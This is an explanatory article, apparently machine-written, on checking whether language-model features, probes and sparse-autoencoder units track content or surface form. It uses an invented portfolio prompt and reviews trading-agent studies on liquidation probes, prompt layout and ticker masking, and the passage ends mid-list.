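# Testing whether a model's internal features track content or surface form

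## What it means for a feature to track content

In much interpretability work on language models, researchers find an internal quantity that rises and falls with some property of the text and name it after that property, such as a truth direction, a risk neuron, or a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Each name is a hypothesis about what the quantity tracks. A quantity that rises on every text about a financial loss may rise because of the loss, or because of the minus signs, one company's name, or the format of the table. To tell these apart, researchers change the text's form while keeping its content and check whether the quantity stays the same. They then change the content while keeping the form and check whether the quantity changes.

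### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the activations at the last token can therefore reflect the whole prompt, so researchers often measure activations there.

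A feature is a single number, computed from a model's activations, that someone claims represents something. It may be the value of one neuron, which is one entry in the list of activations. It may be a weighted sum w·h, where h is the activations and w is a fixed set of weights called a direction. Or it may be the value of one unit in a sparse autoencoder.

Researchers usually use a probe to find a direction for a property they already have in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict a concept from another model's hidden activations. The researcher collects texts, labels each one (large loss or no large loss), runs them through the language model, stores the activations and fits a simple classifier to the labels. If the classifier is linear, its weights are the direction.

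A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that takes the activations h, re-expresses them as a longer list z in which only a few entries are non-zero, and rebuilds h from z as exactly as it can. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)), and rebuilt h = W_dec z + b_dec

Here the W's are weight matrices and the b's are offsets, all trained to minimise the squared error between h and its reconstruction. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative entry to zero. Researchers hope that each entry of z will have one meaning. To identify that meaning, they show a language model some texts on which the entry is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common.

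### How content and form get mixed up

Both methods depend on a collection of texts, and in any collection content and form are correlated. If the researcher's loss-making portfolios all contain minus signs and the profitable ones do not, a probe can reach perfect accuracy by detecting minus signs. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such spurious correlations are a considerable risk because there are so many activations, and they recommend testing probes on texts that differ from the training texts in ways relevant to the task.

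SAE labels have the same weakness. Peng and colleagues reprint seven excerpts from congressional speeches for a feature labeled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". All seven contain "do", "doing" or "action". The label may well be right, since people use those words to complain about inaction, but a feature that tracks only the words could have produced the same list. Their excerpts for a feature about protests are more reassuring, because some use the word "protest" while others don't and are still about people taking to the streets or standing up for their beliefs. The same table lists a feature for "Something that ends in 'it'", which is purely a surface property. SAEs find features of both kinds, and a list of top texts does not always show which kind a feature is.

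### One portfolio, five edits

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that activates strongly on portfolios with large unrealised losses, meaning losses on positions the investor still holds, and labels it "large unrealised loss". The prompt below and all the numbers that go with it are invented.

```
Review the portfolio and decide what to do today.

Ticker | Position   | Unrealised gain/loss
XOM    | 200 shares | -$8,400
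PFE    | 500 shares | +$310
KO     | 150 shares | -$120

Decision:
```

A surface change alters the text and leaves the claimed content as it was. Four kinds matter for a prompt like this one. A layout permutation moves the blocks of the prompt or reformats the data. Here the instruction goes below the figures, the table becomes a list, and losses appear in parentheses, as accountants write them:

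```
XOM: 200 shares, unrealised gain/loss ($8,400)
PFE: 500 shares, unrealised gain/loss $310
KO: 150 shares, unrealised gain/loss ($120)

Review the portfolio and decide what to do today.

Decision:
```

A ticker swap replaces a trading symbol and keeps the figures:

```
CVX    | 200 shares | -$8,400
PFE    | 500 shares | +$310
KO     | 150 shares | -$120
```

Row reordering shuffles the records while each record stays intact:

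```
KO     | 150 shares | -$120
XOM    | 200 shares | -$8,400
PFE    | 500 shares | +$310
```

A style change says the same thing in another register, in this case by rewording the instruction:

```
Hi, could you look over what I'm holding and tell me what we should do today?
```

A content change, by contrast, alters the claimed content and as little else as possible. The loss becomes a gain:

```
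XOM    | 200 shares | +$8,400
PFE    | 500 shares | +$310
KO     | 150 shares | -$120
```

This last edit changes a single character, while the layout permutation changes most of the prompt. A feature that tracks content should still change a lot under the single-character edit and barely change under the permutation.

Every version ends in "Decision:", and the researcher reads the feature at that final colon. Without a shared ending, permuting the layout would also change which token the reading comes from. Reading the feature earlier, such as at the last figure in the XOM row of the original table, would be worse. Activations there cannot depend on the PFE and KO rows below, so swapping those two rows would not change the reading for any feature, whether or not it tracks content.

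### The surface effect, the content effect and their ratio

Write f(x) for the feature's activation on prompt x, t(x) for the prompt after a surface change t, and c(x) for the prompt after a content change c. Then:

surface effect of t = mean over prompts x of |f(t(x)) − f(x)|

content effect of c = mean over prompts x of |f(c(x)) − f(x)|

ratio = surface effect ÷ content effect

Without the absolute value, changes in opposite directions would cancel. If a ticker swap raises the feature by 1.2 on one prompt and lowers it by 1.2 on another, the average change is zero, but the surface effect is 1.2.

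Here are the activations of three imaginary features on the portfolio prompt. The loss feature responds to losses, as its label suggests. The minus-sign feature's activation is 3.0 times the number of minus signs in the prompt. The constant feature's activation is always 2.0.

| Version of the prompt | Loss feature | Minus-sign feature | Constant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
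| Layout permutation | 5.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Ticker swap | 5.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Row reordering | 6.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Style change | 5.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Content change | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With a single prompt, the mean is just the one difference. The loss feature's surface effects range from 0.1 (ticker swap) to 0.4 (layout permutation) and its content effect is 5.5, so its ratios of surface effect to content effect are between about 0.02 and 0.07.

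The constant feature has a surface effect of exactly zero under all four edits. On an invariance test alone it beats the loss feature, although it carries no information about losses or anything else. Its content effect, also zero, gives it away, and the ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined. A feature that is almost constant causes the same trouble in a less obvious form. If it moves by 0.003 under a ticker swap and by 0.002 when the loss turns into a gain, the surface effect looks negligible and the ratio is 1.5. So a researcher has to report the content effect next to the surface effect, and both in raw form as well as the ratio. (How small a surface effect has to be before it counts as absent is a matter for an equivalence test with a margin fixed beforehand, which "How to design and report a check" takes up.)

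The minus-sign feature is harder to identify as a surface feature. It passes three of the four surface changes perfectly, and its content effect is 3.0 because turning the loss into a gain removes one of the two minus signs. It fails only the layout permutation, with a ratio of 2.0, and only because that version writes losses in parentheses. Averaging the four surface effects would give 1.5 and a ratio of 0.5, which looks like a partial success, so it is better to report each surface change separately. The content effect also depends on the form used to measure it. The parentheses layout has no minus signs to remove, so the feature's content effect there would be zero. Checking for this requires a crossed design, in which every content appears in every form ("Separating content from form when the two occur together").

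The ratio also depends on which content change the researcher chooses. A drastic edit, such as turning a loss of 8,400 dollars into an equal gain, makes the denominator large, while shrinking the loss to 8,000 dollars would make it small. Nor can changing a loss to a gain show that the feature is about *large* losses. To show that, the researcher would have to cut the loss to 84 dollars and see the feature's activation fall too.

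### Earlier versions of the same idea

Vision researchers met the constant-feature problem well before language models were the main object of study. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) measured how often each unit of an image network fires on transformed (rotated, shifted) versions of the images that excite it most, then divided that by how often it fires on random images. They set each unit's threshold so that it fired on about 1% of random images. A unit that fires on 40% of the transformed images therefore scores about 40. They divided by the random-image rate to rule out units that fire on everything, which would score only 1.

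In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) start from the strict definition of invariance, f(t(x)) = f(x) for every x, and relax it to the variance of an activation across transformations of the same input, divided by its variance across different inputs. A ratio of zero means exact invariance, and they treat anything below 1 as approximate invariance. For dead units, where both variances are zero, they set the ratio to 1 "as a compromise". They also concede that such numbers lack a proper theory of approximate invariance, and the same limitation applies to the ratio of surface effect to content effect.

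Their denominator is general variation between inputs, which is too lenient for testing a specific label. For example, a feature that follows prompt length might have a variance of 4.0 across a varied set of portfolios and 0.04 under ticker swaps. The ratio is 0.01, so the feature looks highly invariant, but a content change aimed at the label, such as turning a loss into a gain, shows that the feature doesn't respond to it.

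Sparse features are zero on most texts, so averaging over all prompts can hide a large surface effect. Suppose a feature is active on one prompt in a hundred, and the layout permutation always reduces it from 6.0 to zero. Averaged over all hundred prompts, the surface effect is 0.06. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, a 2020 study of image networks, avoids this problem by measuring a neuron's invariance only on the images that activate it. The same restriction makes sense for text, but on its own it misses cases where a new layout activates the feature for a portfolio that has no loss in it, so the prompt set also needs some portfolios without losses.

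### Why the whole state cannot be invariant

The model essentially never arrives at the same internal state for the table and for the list, so one has to choose which feature to look at. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same final-layer activations at the last token, which is what "injective" means here. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a finite context length, whose starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and which are trained for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

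The proof treats the squared distance between the states of two given prompts as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning roughly that a power series describes it around each point, so the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a nonzero polynomial has only isolated roots. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, using an attention head at the last position that attends to the first token where they differ and copies it forward. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero. It remains zero after training, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the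 space of weights but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

Most of the assumptions are mild. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 model families, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use real-analytic activation functions. One can build a collision by hand by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the input. If two tickers shared an embedding, swapping them would have no effect anywhere in the network. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the analysis to each layer separately and notes that it does not cover networks with the ReLU activation function (at least formally), nor gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common in practice. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

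Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether different prompts ever produce the same last-token state. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed corpus and Python code, compared all pairs (about 5 billion), and found no collisions, meaning that no two states matched within numerical tolerance. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again with no collisions. These tests still cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits also produced no collisions, but when von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models to 4 bits, a modest number appeared, mostly in deeper layers.

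One of the smaller experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues comes close to a layout permutation. They wrote pairs of translation and addition prompts that had the same correct answer and differed only in the delimiter, which was an arrow in one version and a colon or an equals sign in the other. Across roughly 140,000 pairs and three models, the states at the delimiter always differed clearly. The closest pairs they found anywhere in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were mostly code snippets that differed only in trailing blank lines, and even those had distinct states.

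So a table and a list with the same figures give different states, and "the model represents the two prompts identically" is false for practically any pair of prompts. What can be true is that one particular readout ignores the difference. For a direction w,

f(t(x)) − f(x) = w · (h(t(x)) − h(x))

Injectivity means that the bracket is not zero, but the product can still be zero if the surface change moves the state at right angles to w. Suppose a three-number state goes from (6, 1, 0) to (6, 0, 4) when a table becomes a list. The value along (1, 0, 0) is 6 both times, while the value along (0, 0, 1) goes from 0 to 4, so that direction would make a good detector of lists. Evidence about one direction therefore doesn't establish how the other behaves. SAE units can also ignore a difference by staying at zero in both versions. With TopK, a unit can drop to zero because other units now rank higher,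 even when its own input has not changed.

The model's output probabilities probably can't be exactly the same for two layouts either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities. Two layouts can still lead to the same decision, because choosing the most likely token discards small differences in probability.

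### Decoding, tracking and use

"The model represents large unrealised losses" can mean at least three things, and researchers often slide from one to another:

- Someone can decode the property from the activations. The evidence is a probe's accuracy on texts it has not seen.
- A feature tracks the property across changes of form. The evidence is a small surface effect together with a large content effect.
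- The model uses the feature. The evidence is an intervention: the researcher deletes, raises or replaces the feature while the model runs, and its behaviour changes accordingly.

Decoding is the weakest of these. If each state identifies its prompt uniquely (injectivity), it contains every property the prompt determines, including the number of commas, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could extract any of them. A successful linear probe also shows that the property is easy to read off, but not what the probe is detecting. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes.

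Showing that a feature tracks content does not show that the model uses it. The closest case to the portfolio example is *Representation Without Control* (2026), which tested whether Gemma, Google's family of open models, distinguishes realised gains and losses from those still on paper. A linear direction at layer 18 separated the two, even on prompts that were not used to build it, but steering the model along that direction did not reliably control its risk choices. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found something similar in small models that process nested brackets, a task where the right answer is known exactly. Nesting depth and distance could still be decoded on sequences unlike the training data, but deleting the corresponding directions had almost no effect on behaviour.

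A probe's direction alone doesn't show which features matter for behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe down into SAE features and deleted different sets of them. Deleting features chosen for both their alignment with the probe's weights and how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as deleting features chosen for alignment alone.

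Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision models that count objects, replacing some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A model can also use a feature that fails every surface check. If a trading model's decisions depended on the minus-sign feature, it might sell when shown the table and hold when shown the list. The failed check would then be evidence about the model's behavior as well as the feature's label.

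A model's behaviour alone does not show whether a particular feature tracks content. A model may make the same decision when the same data appears as a table, as a list or with its rows reordered, but reach it through some other feature while the labelled feature's activation varies widely. A change of decision may also come from a part of the network that the researcher never measured. Many tests that swap names or shuffle tables record only outputs, so they provide evidence about what the model does but cannot confirm or refute a label on one of its features.

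## A risk signal read from a trading agent's prompt

The DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs fleets of AI trading agents, has tested a claim much like the "large unrealised loss" label on the invented portfolio. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) asked whether a neural network's encoding of an agent's prompt helps predict which positions will end in liquidation, beyond what 25 ordinary variables predict. They found a small gain, but it appeared only after the network had read the order the agent had already written.

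### The positions and the question

The agents traded perpetual futures (contracts that follow a coin's price and have no expiry date) on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Users created the agents, wrote their strategies in plain text and set five sliders, including risk tolerance and trading frequency. Most accounts were paper accounts, which started with $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices.

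The positions were leveraged, with a median leverage of 5× in this fleet. At 5×, a trader puts up one dollar of collateral for every five dollars of the position, so a price move of about 20% in the wrong direction wipes out the collateral. The exchange forcibly closes the position shortly before that point, which is called a liquidation. Of the 6,390 positions in the test, 205 (3.2%) were liquidated. The group's simulated exchange liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real one would have, so the label only approximates what would have happened with real money.

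Barton and colleagues first fitted a classifier to 25 variables and froze it as a baseline. They call these variables "concrete features", but none is an internal activation. Their paper does not list the 25, so a reader cannot tell whether the order's leverage, symbol and side (long or short) are all among them. Next they gave the prompts to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, and added its activations to the baseline. If the classifier improved, the activations held information about liquidation that the 25 variables lacked.

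They registered this plan on 25 and 26 July 2026. The fleet's positions date from 8 June to 24 July, so the data already existed. Registration stopped them from changing the analysis after seeing the result, but anything they had already noticed in the data could have influenced the question.

### The size of the gain

The classifier was scored by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Suppose we sort the positions from riskiest to safest by the classifier's output and flag them one at a time from the top. Precision is the share of flagged positions that were liquidated, and recall is the share of all liquidations flagged so far. PR-AUC is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. If two positions out of ten were liquidated and the classifier ranked them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first liquidation and 2/4 at the second, so PR-AUC is 0.75. Sorting a large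 set at random gives a PR-AUC of about the share of positives, which was 0.032 in this study's data, whereas it gives an ordinary AUC of about 0.5.

The 25 variables scored 0.1145, about three and a half times the score from guessing. Their ordinary AUC was 0.822, but liquidations are so rare that even a decent ranking leaves them outnumbered by survivors among the positions ranked riskiest. With one position in ten flagged, the 25 variables caught 57 of the 205 liquidations, and 91% of the flags were false alarms.

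Adding the activations raised PR-AUC by 0.0150, with a 90% interval from 0.0013 to 0.0312. At the same flagging budget, the number of liquidations caught rose from 57 to 71. The gain persisted against several stronger baselines, including one with the full displayed state (0.0153) and one with 78 pairwise interactions (0.0170). The result is still marginal, because a 95% interval would be about a fifth wider and, if the errors are roughly normal, would just include zero. Barton and colleagues call the finding provisional.

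They also tried a lexical baseline, TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives more weight to rare ones. Adding it lowered PR-AUC by 0.0056, so they concluded that the gain was not lexical. If they had stopped there, the network would have seemed to detect some danger in the situation that the prompt's vocabulary did not reveal.

### Where in the prompt the gain appears

They went on to test whether the gain depended on how far into the prompt the network had read. The text they gave to Qwen3.5-4B included a line with the agent's order. Since activations never depend on later tokens, those from before that line reflect only the situation, while those from after it can reflect the order too. The test works like this:

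1. Choose four points in the same text, three before the order line and one after it.
2. At each point, pool the activations, which means combining them into one list of numbers.
3. Add each list separately to the same 25 variables.
4. Compare the four changes in PR-AUC.

| Where the activations were pooled | Change in PR-AUC | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First point before the order | −0.0094 | includes zero |
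| Second point before the order | −0.0040 | includes zero |
| Third point before the order | −0.0029 | includes zero |
| After the order line | +0.0150 | +0.0013 to +0.0312 |

From activations after the order line, a probe could also decode the order's side and symbol, with scores of 0.998 to 0.999. Scores for decoding liquidation rose from between 0.571 and 0.615 before the line to 0.712 after it. If those are AUCs, as seems likely, the activations alone still ranked positions worse than the 25 variables did.

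The three early readings give no sign that the network registers danger in the situation before anyone has acted on it. The late reading can be explained by the network copying the order into its activations. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one contains an order at 3× leverage and the other an order at 20×. The first position can survive a fall of about 30%, while a fall of about 5% wipes out the second. Copying the order would help a classifier rank the second position as riskier, even if the network had anticipated nothing. Barton and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, that the representation echoes the order text and there is no risk signal to collect before the decision.

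The failure of the lexical baseline does not establish the claim. TF-IDF ignores word order, so if a coin's symbol occurs in both the market data and the order, word counts cannot show whether the agent is buying that coin or only looking at it. A language model can tell the difference by reading the order line, so its activations can outperform word counts just by parsing one line of text correctly. TF-IDF also tends to produce many columns, and with only 205 liquidations to learn from, a classifier may miss a real lexical signal.

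The evidence against foresight is inconclusive. Only one of the four readings shows a gain clearly above zero, but the increase from the third reading to the fourth is +0.0179, with an interval from −0.0026 to +0.0430. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not firmly establish that the last two readings differ, and a small early signal could have gone undetected. Near-perfect decoding of side and symbol shows that those two facts are available, but not that they produce the gain. A more direct test would change only the leverage on the order line, or add all the terms of the order to the baseline and see whether the gain disappears.

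### The encoder was not the trader

The trading decisions came from qwen3.7-plus, a larger model that the group used through an API, without access to its activations. The probe therefore shows what Qwen3.5-4B can extract from the text that qwen3.7-plus worked with. Barton and colleagues limit their claim to "a neural encoder of this state carries risk information", and they rule out saying "the agent knew".

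This is decoding, the weakest of the three meanings of "the model represents large unrealised losses", and it was tested in a model that was not doing the trading. Even a clear gain before the order line would have shown only that the danger could be read from the prompt, not that the trading model represented it or used it. The group tried one other set of white-box probes, on 689 recorded traces, while looking for any source of information about which trades would be profitable. Those probes added 0.001 to 0.003 over concrete variables, no more than the same procedure produced on shuffled data.

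### The four edits the study did not make

Barton and colleagues varied where they read the activations and what the baseline contained, but they made none of the four surface changes to the prompts. All four would take little work to add, because the encoder is open and the outcomes are on record. One could edit the stored text, rerun the encoder, apply the same fitted classifier and measure how much the predicted risk changes. Raising the leverage on the order line would provide a content change for comparison.

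Of the four readings, only the last in the text comes after the order, so the reading-position test cannot separate the effect of the order from the effect of reading later. Moving the order line to the top and reading at a shared final token would separate the two. If the order supplies the gain, the gain should then appear at every later point, including those that previously showed no gain. Reformatting the order line, for example as a table row instead of a sentence, would test whether the classifier depends on how the order is written.

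The risk signal may depend partly on the coin's name. The ticker symbol is almost perfectly decodable, the fleet traded about 100 different contracts, and some coins are far more volatile than others. The encoder may have learned from its training data that certain names are dangerous, or the classifier may have learned it from the 205 liquidations. Replacing the symbol throughout the prompt with an invented one, while keeping the figures, would show how much of the gain depends on the name. Masked-ticker trading tests do the same for agents' decisions. If the effect is large, "risk in the displayed market state" would be the wrong label for the signal, though the signal could still be useful because a coin's reputation can be real evidence of risk.

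The leaderboard of coins in the prompt is the natural target for row reordering. If the predicted risk changes when the rows are shuffled, the signal depends partly on the position of the traded coin's row. But because the leaderboard is a ranking, shuffling it changes content as well as form unless each row also states its rank or percentage change.

A style change would reword the users' strategy text. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents with momentum strategies (buying what is already rising) and the trading-frequency slider set to its maximum. Those agents held about 11% of the positions, so their liquidation rate was around 18%, compared with a little over 1% for everyone else. The phrases momentum traders use therefore correlate with liquidation, and a network could score well by recognising them. If the strategy text comes before the points where the early readings were taken,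 this probably did not happen here, because those readings added nothing to the baseline. That result would not rule it out for a probe on another dataset.

Careful-sounding words also accompanied higher risk in the fleet. When the group asked agents to state their distance from liquidation before entering a trade, the agents did so in 45% of entry turns. Those positions were liquidated 5.8% of the time, against 1.2% for the rest. Barton and colleagues think that stating the distance marks aggressive intent. A feature that responded only to the phrase "liquidation distance" would look like a working risk detector on this data, but testing it with a paraphrase would show that it tracked only the wording.

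### When the layout ought to change the answer

All four edits are based on the assumption that a content feature should stay the same when the form changes. The same fleet shows why applying that rule needs care. Each agent's prompt displayed nine coins: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the top three by trading volume. Agents could trade many other coins, yet 46.5% of their new positions were in displayed ones, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random from the available coins.

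Part of that preference could arise because displayed coins have moved more. Barton and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. The prompt included the third-ranked gainer but not the fourth, although the market state of coins around the cut-off was statistically indistinguishable. Agents chose coins just inside the cut-off 1.75 times as often as coins just outside it (interval 1.49 to 2.06), with 290 entries at rank three and 160 at rank four. The group calls this the one clean causal result in its record. The test measured behaviour but no internal features.

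Whether the display counts as form or content depends on the label under test. The market is the same whether or not the prompt shows the fourth-ranked coin, so a feature labelled "this coin is rising fast" would be suspect if it changed when the designer moved the cut-off. If the prompt omits the coin, though, the model may have no information about it. A feature labelled "candidate for purchase" should change, because the display alters which coins the agent considers. If that feature did not change when the cut-off moved, it could not explain the agents' choices.

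The display adds and removes facts from the prompt, so it changes more than the layout. A case closer to a pure layout change comes from the group's previous deployment, in which 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was moved from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first before launch, the share of agents' reasoning traces that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. The paper reports no change in the model, the wording or the market. But the new prompt also introduced numerical floors on how often agents should hold back from trading, so the move may not account for the whole rise.

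That move should not affect a feature that tracks the level of fees, since the fee is 2.3% in both versions, but it should affect a feature that tracks how much fees weigh in the decision. A researcher therefore needs to say which of the two the label means before running a layout permutation, and also check whether the permutation changes the agent's decisions. If it does, some internal quantity must change too, which may or may not be the labelled feature.

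In the earlier paper, Barton and colleagues also cite an April 2026 post in which Concordance found structured internal representations of the market in models reading DX-style trading prompts, along with "causal handles" for some market signals. These findings would go further than the liquidation probe, towards evidence that the models use what they represent. Barton and colleagues summarize the post only briefly and don't mention any of the four surface changes.

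### Word statistics and a stand-in model in TradeArena

A second trading study, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026), uses lexical controls for a different purpose. Xue looked for warning signs in what agents write before their portfolios lose value. The testbed, TradeArena, records every plan, order and risk report. In the runs discussed here, language models made 52 weekly decisions about how to divide money among the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ethereum.

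Xue turned each week's written plan into a vector and compared the four weeks before a loss with normal weeks. The main measure was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which a group of vectors spreads. Across 80 loss points from eight runs, effective rank was lower before the loss in 97.5% of cases with vectors from a hashing method, and in 85% with vectors from latent semantic analysis, which compresses TF-IDF word counts.

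Agents under stress might repeat themselves, which would also shrink the spread. To test this, Xue measured the ratio of distinct words to total words, and the entropy of the word frequencies, around 200 loss points from 20 runs. The effective rank fell in 97% of cases, while the word ratio changed by −0.002 and the entropy by +0.045, so repetition does not explain the fall. But this control is weaker than the DX group's TF-IDF baseline, because it measures only how varied the vocabulary is. Agents could switch from words about momentum to words about losses without changing either number.

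The study's own encodings suggest that surface text is enough to detect much of the signal. On the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro runs, Xue compared the hashed vectors with vectors from BGE-M3, a modern neural text encoder. Both showed the contraction before every loss point. They also separated pre-loss weeks from normal ones about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.935 and 0.922 for hashing and 0.921 and 0.945 for BGE-M3. Xue reasonably takes this agreement as evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of hashing. But because a crude encoding of the text does as well as a neural one, the agreement also gives reason to doubt that the signal goes beyond wording.

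The contraction itself is also open to doubt. Four vectors will usually spread over fewer directions than forty, and four consecutive weeks resemble one another more than weeks scattered over a year. Unless the normal weeks were also grouped into runs of four, the four weeks before any date would show some contraction. By the usual definition, 52 vectors cannot have an effective rank above 52, yet the reported falls with BGE-M3 are 280 and 253, so the calculation must use another formula. The 200 loss points come from 20 runs of 52 weeks, ten per run, so they are far from 200 independent observations.

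Two further tests changed the input. In the first, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 returned only their portfolio weights. With no written reasoning, there was no language signal to measure. The signal left in the weights was small and inconsistent, with effective rank falling by 1.98 for GPT-5.5 and 0.33 for Claude, and rising slightly for Gemini. In the second, Xue added random noise to the market prices. The results for the written plans were identical at 0%, 5% and 10% noise because the noise changed only the price data, not the recorded plans. Like the constant feature's perfect score, this result does not show that the measurement is robust, because the edit never reached the text being measured.

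The hidden-state check is the closest TradeArena comes to measuring an internal feature. Xue fed the recorded decisions of two runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Gemini 3.1 Pro, into Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and averaged its last-layer activations over each text. The activations contracted before every loss point in both runs. For GPT-5.5, latent semantic analysis, a word-based encoding of the same texts, also showed contraction before every loss point, so there is little sign that the activations reflected anything beyond wording. For Gemini, it showed contraction before only 40% of loss points, and the two measures were negatively correlated (−0.275). The Gemini run is the only one in which the activations showed something that the word-based encoding did not.

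As in the DX study, a separate model processed the text in place of the trading models. The DX encoder at least processed the prompt, including the part before the decision, whereas Qwen2.5-0.5B processed what the agents wrote after deciding. Xue describes the geometry as a diagnostic of an agent's text and actions, and makes no claim about the trading models' internal states.

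## Swapping tickers and other names

Barton and colleagues did not establish how much of their liquidation signal came from the coin's name. Swapping the ticker would test this directly, but the meaning of the result would depend on the replacement symbol, because a ticker gives a language model much more information than which row is which.

### What a ticker carries

Training data contain a lot of market commentary, so a model can associate a familiar ticker with the company's past prices, industry and reputation. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave trading agents only prices, volumes and indicators computed from them. One agent still justified buying SH600519 by calling it "Kweichow Moutai, liquor leader", a description it could not have got from price data. In another order, the same agent mentioned a jump in the chipmaker SMIC's shares on 18 October. Zhu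 and colleagues count this as a memory, although the agent's recent price data may have included that day.

A company's sector and fame can affect a model's judgement even when the model remembers no particular price. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found that models prefer some sectors and company sizes to others, and that some of these preferences persisted despite contrary evidence. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on financial news favoured companies with heavy press coverage and undervalued obscure ones.

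The replacement ticker should also have as many tokens as the original. A tokenizer may keep a common symbol whole and split a rare one into three or four pieces, so swapping one for the other shifts every later token by two or three positions. A position-sensitive feature would then change for a reason unrelated to the company.

Some tickers encode facts that matter for trading. On the Chinese exchanges, the first digits of a share's code show which board it trades on, and the board determines how far the price may move in a day. The limit is 10% either way on the main boards and 20% for codes that begin with 688. Replacing a code with one from another board therefore changes content as well as form.

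### Four swaps and what each rules out

In the invented portfolio, XOM (Exxon) lost 8,400 dollars and KO (Coca-Cola) lost 120. A researcher can replace XOM with another real ticker from the same sector (CVX, for Chevron), with an invented one (ZQXV) or with a mask (asset_0001). She can also swap XOM and KO within the prompt, so that KO has the larger loss.

Here are five imaginary features, each with a value of 6 when active and 0 otherwise. The loss feature is active when any position has a large loss, the Exxon feature when XOM appears anywhere, and the oil feature when any oil company appears. The oil-loss feature is active when an oil company has the large loss. The format feature is active when the row with the large loss begins with a symbol in capitals.

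| Version | Loss | Exxon | Oil | Oil-loss | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Another real ticker (CVX) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Invented ticker (ZQXV) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mask (asset_0001) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange of XOM and KO | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If a feature stays the same when CVX replaces XOM, it does not depend on Exxon in particular or on anything the model memorized about Exxon's share price. It may still depend on the oil industry or on the company being famous. Swapping in a company from another sector would test for the industry, and swapping in an obscure company would test for fame.

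An invented ticker rules out stored knowledge about any company, provided that no exchange uses the symbol and the model does not take it for a misspelling of a real one. A mask also rules out dependence on a ticker-like string, but it makes the prompt unusual and may signal that someone has hidden something. If a feature changes under a mask but not under an invented ticker, the missing company knowledge is not the cause, because the invented ticker removes that knowledge too.

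Exchanging two tickers leaves the same names in the prompt, so any change in the feature must come from which name goes with which figures, or from the order of the names. The Exxon feature passes this test even though it has nothing to do with losses, so an exchange cannot replace the other three swaps. For a feature labelled "Exxon is losing money", the exchange changes the content, because it moves the large loss to another company.

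### Hiding names from trading agents

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark, KTD-FIN, to separate what trading agents remember from what they work out. The agents manage a simulated portfolio of shares in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, on historical data from 2024 to April 2026. The benchmark has four levels of masking:

- *bright*: real tickers and real dates
- *stock-blind*: aliases such as asset_0006, with real dates
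- *date-blind*: real tickers, with numbered days in place of dates
- *blinded*: aliases and numbered days

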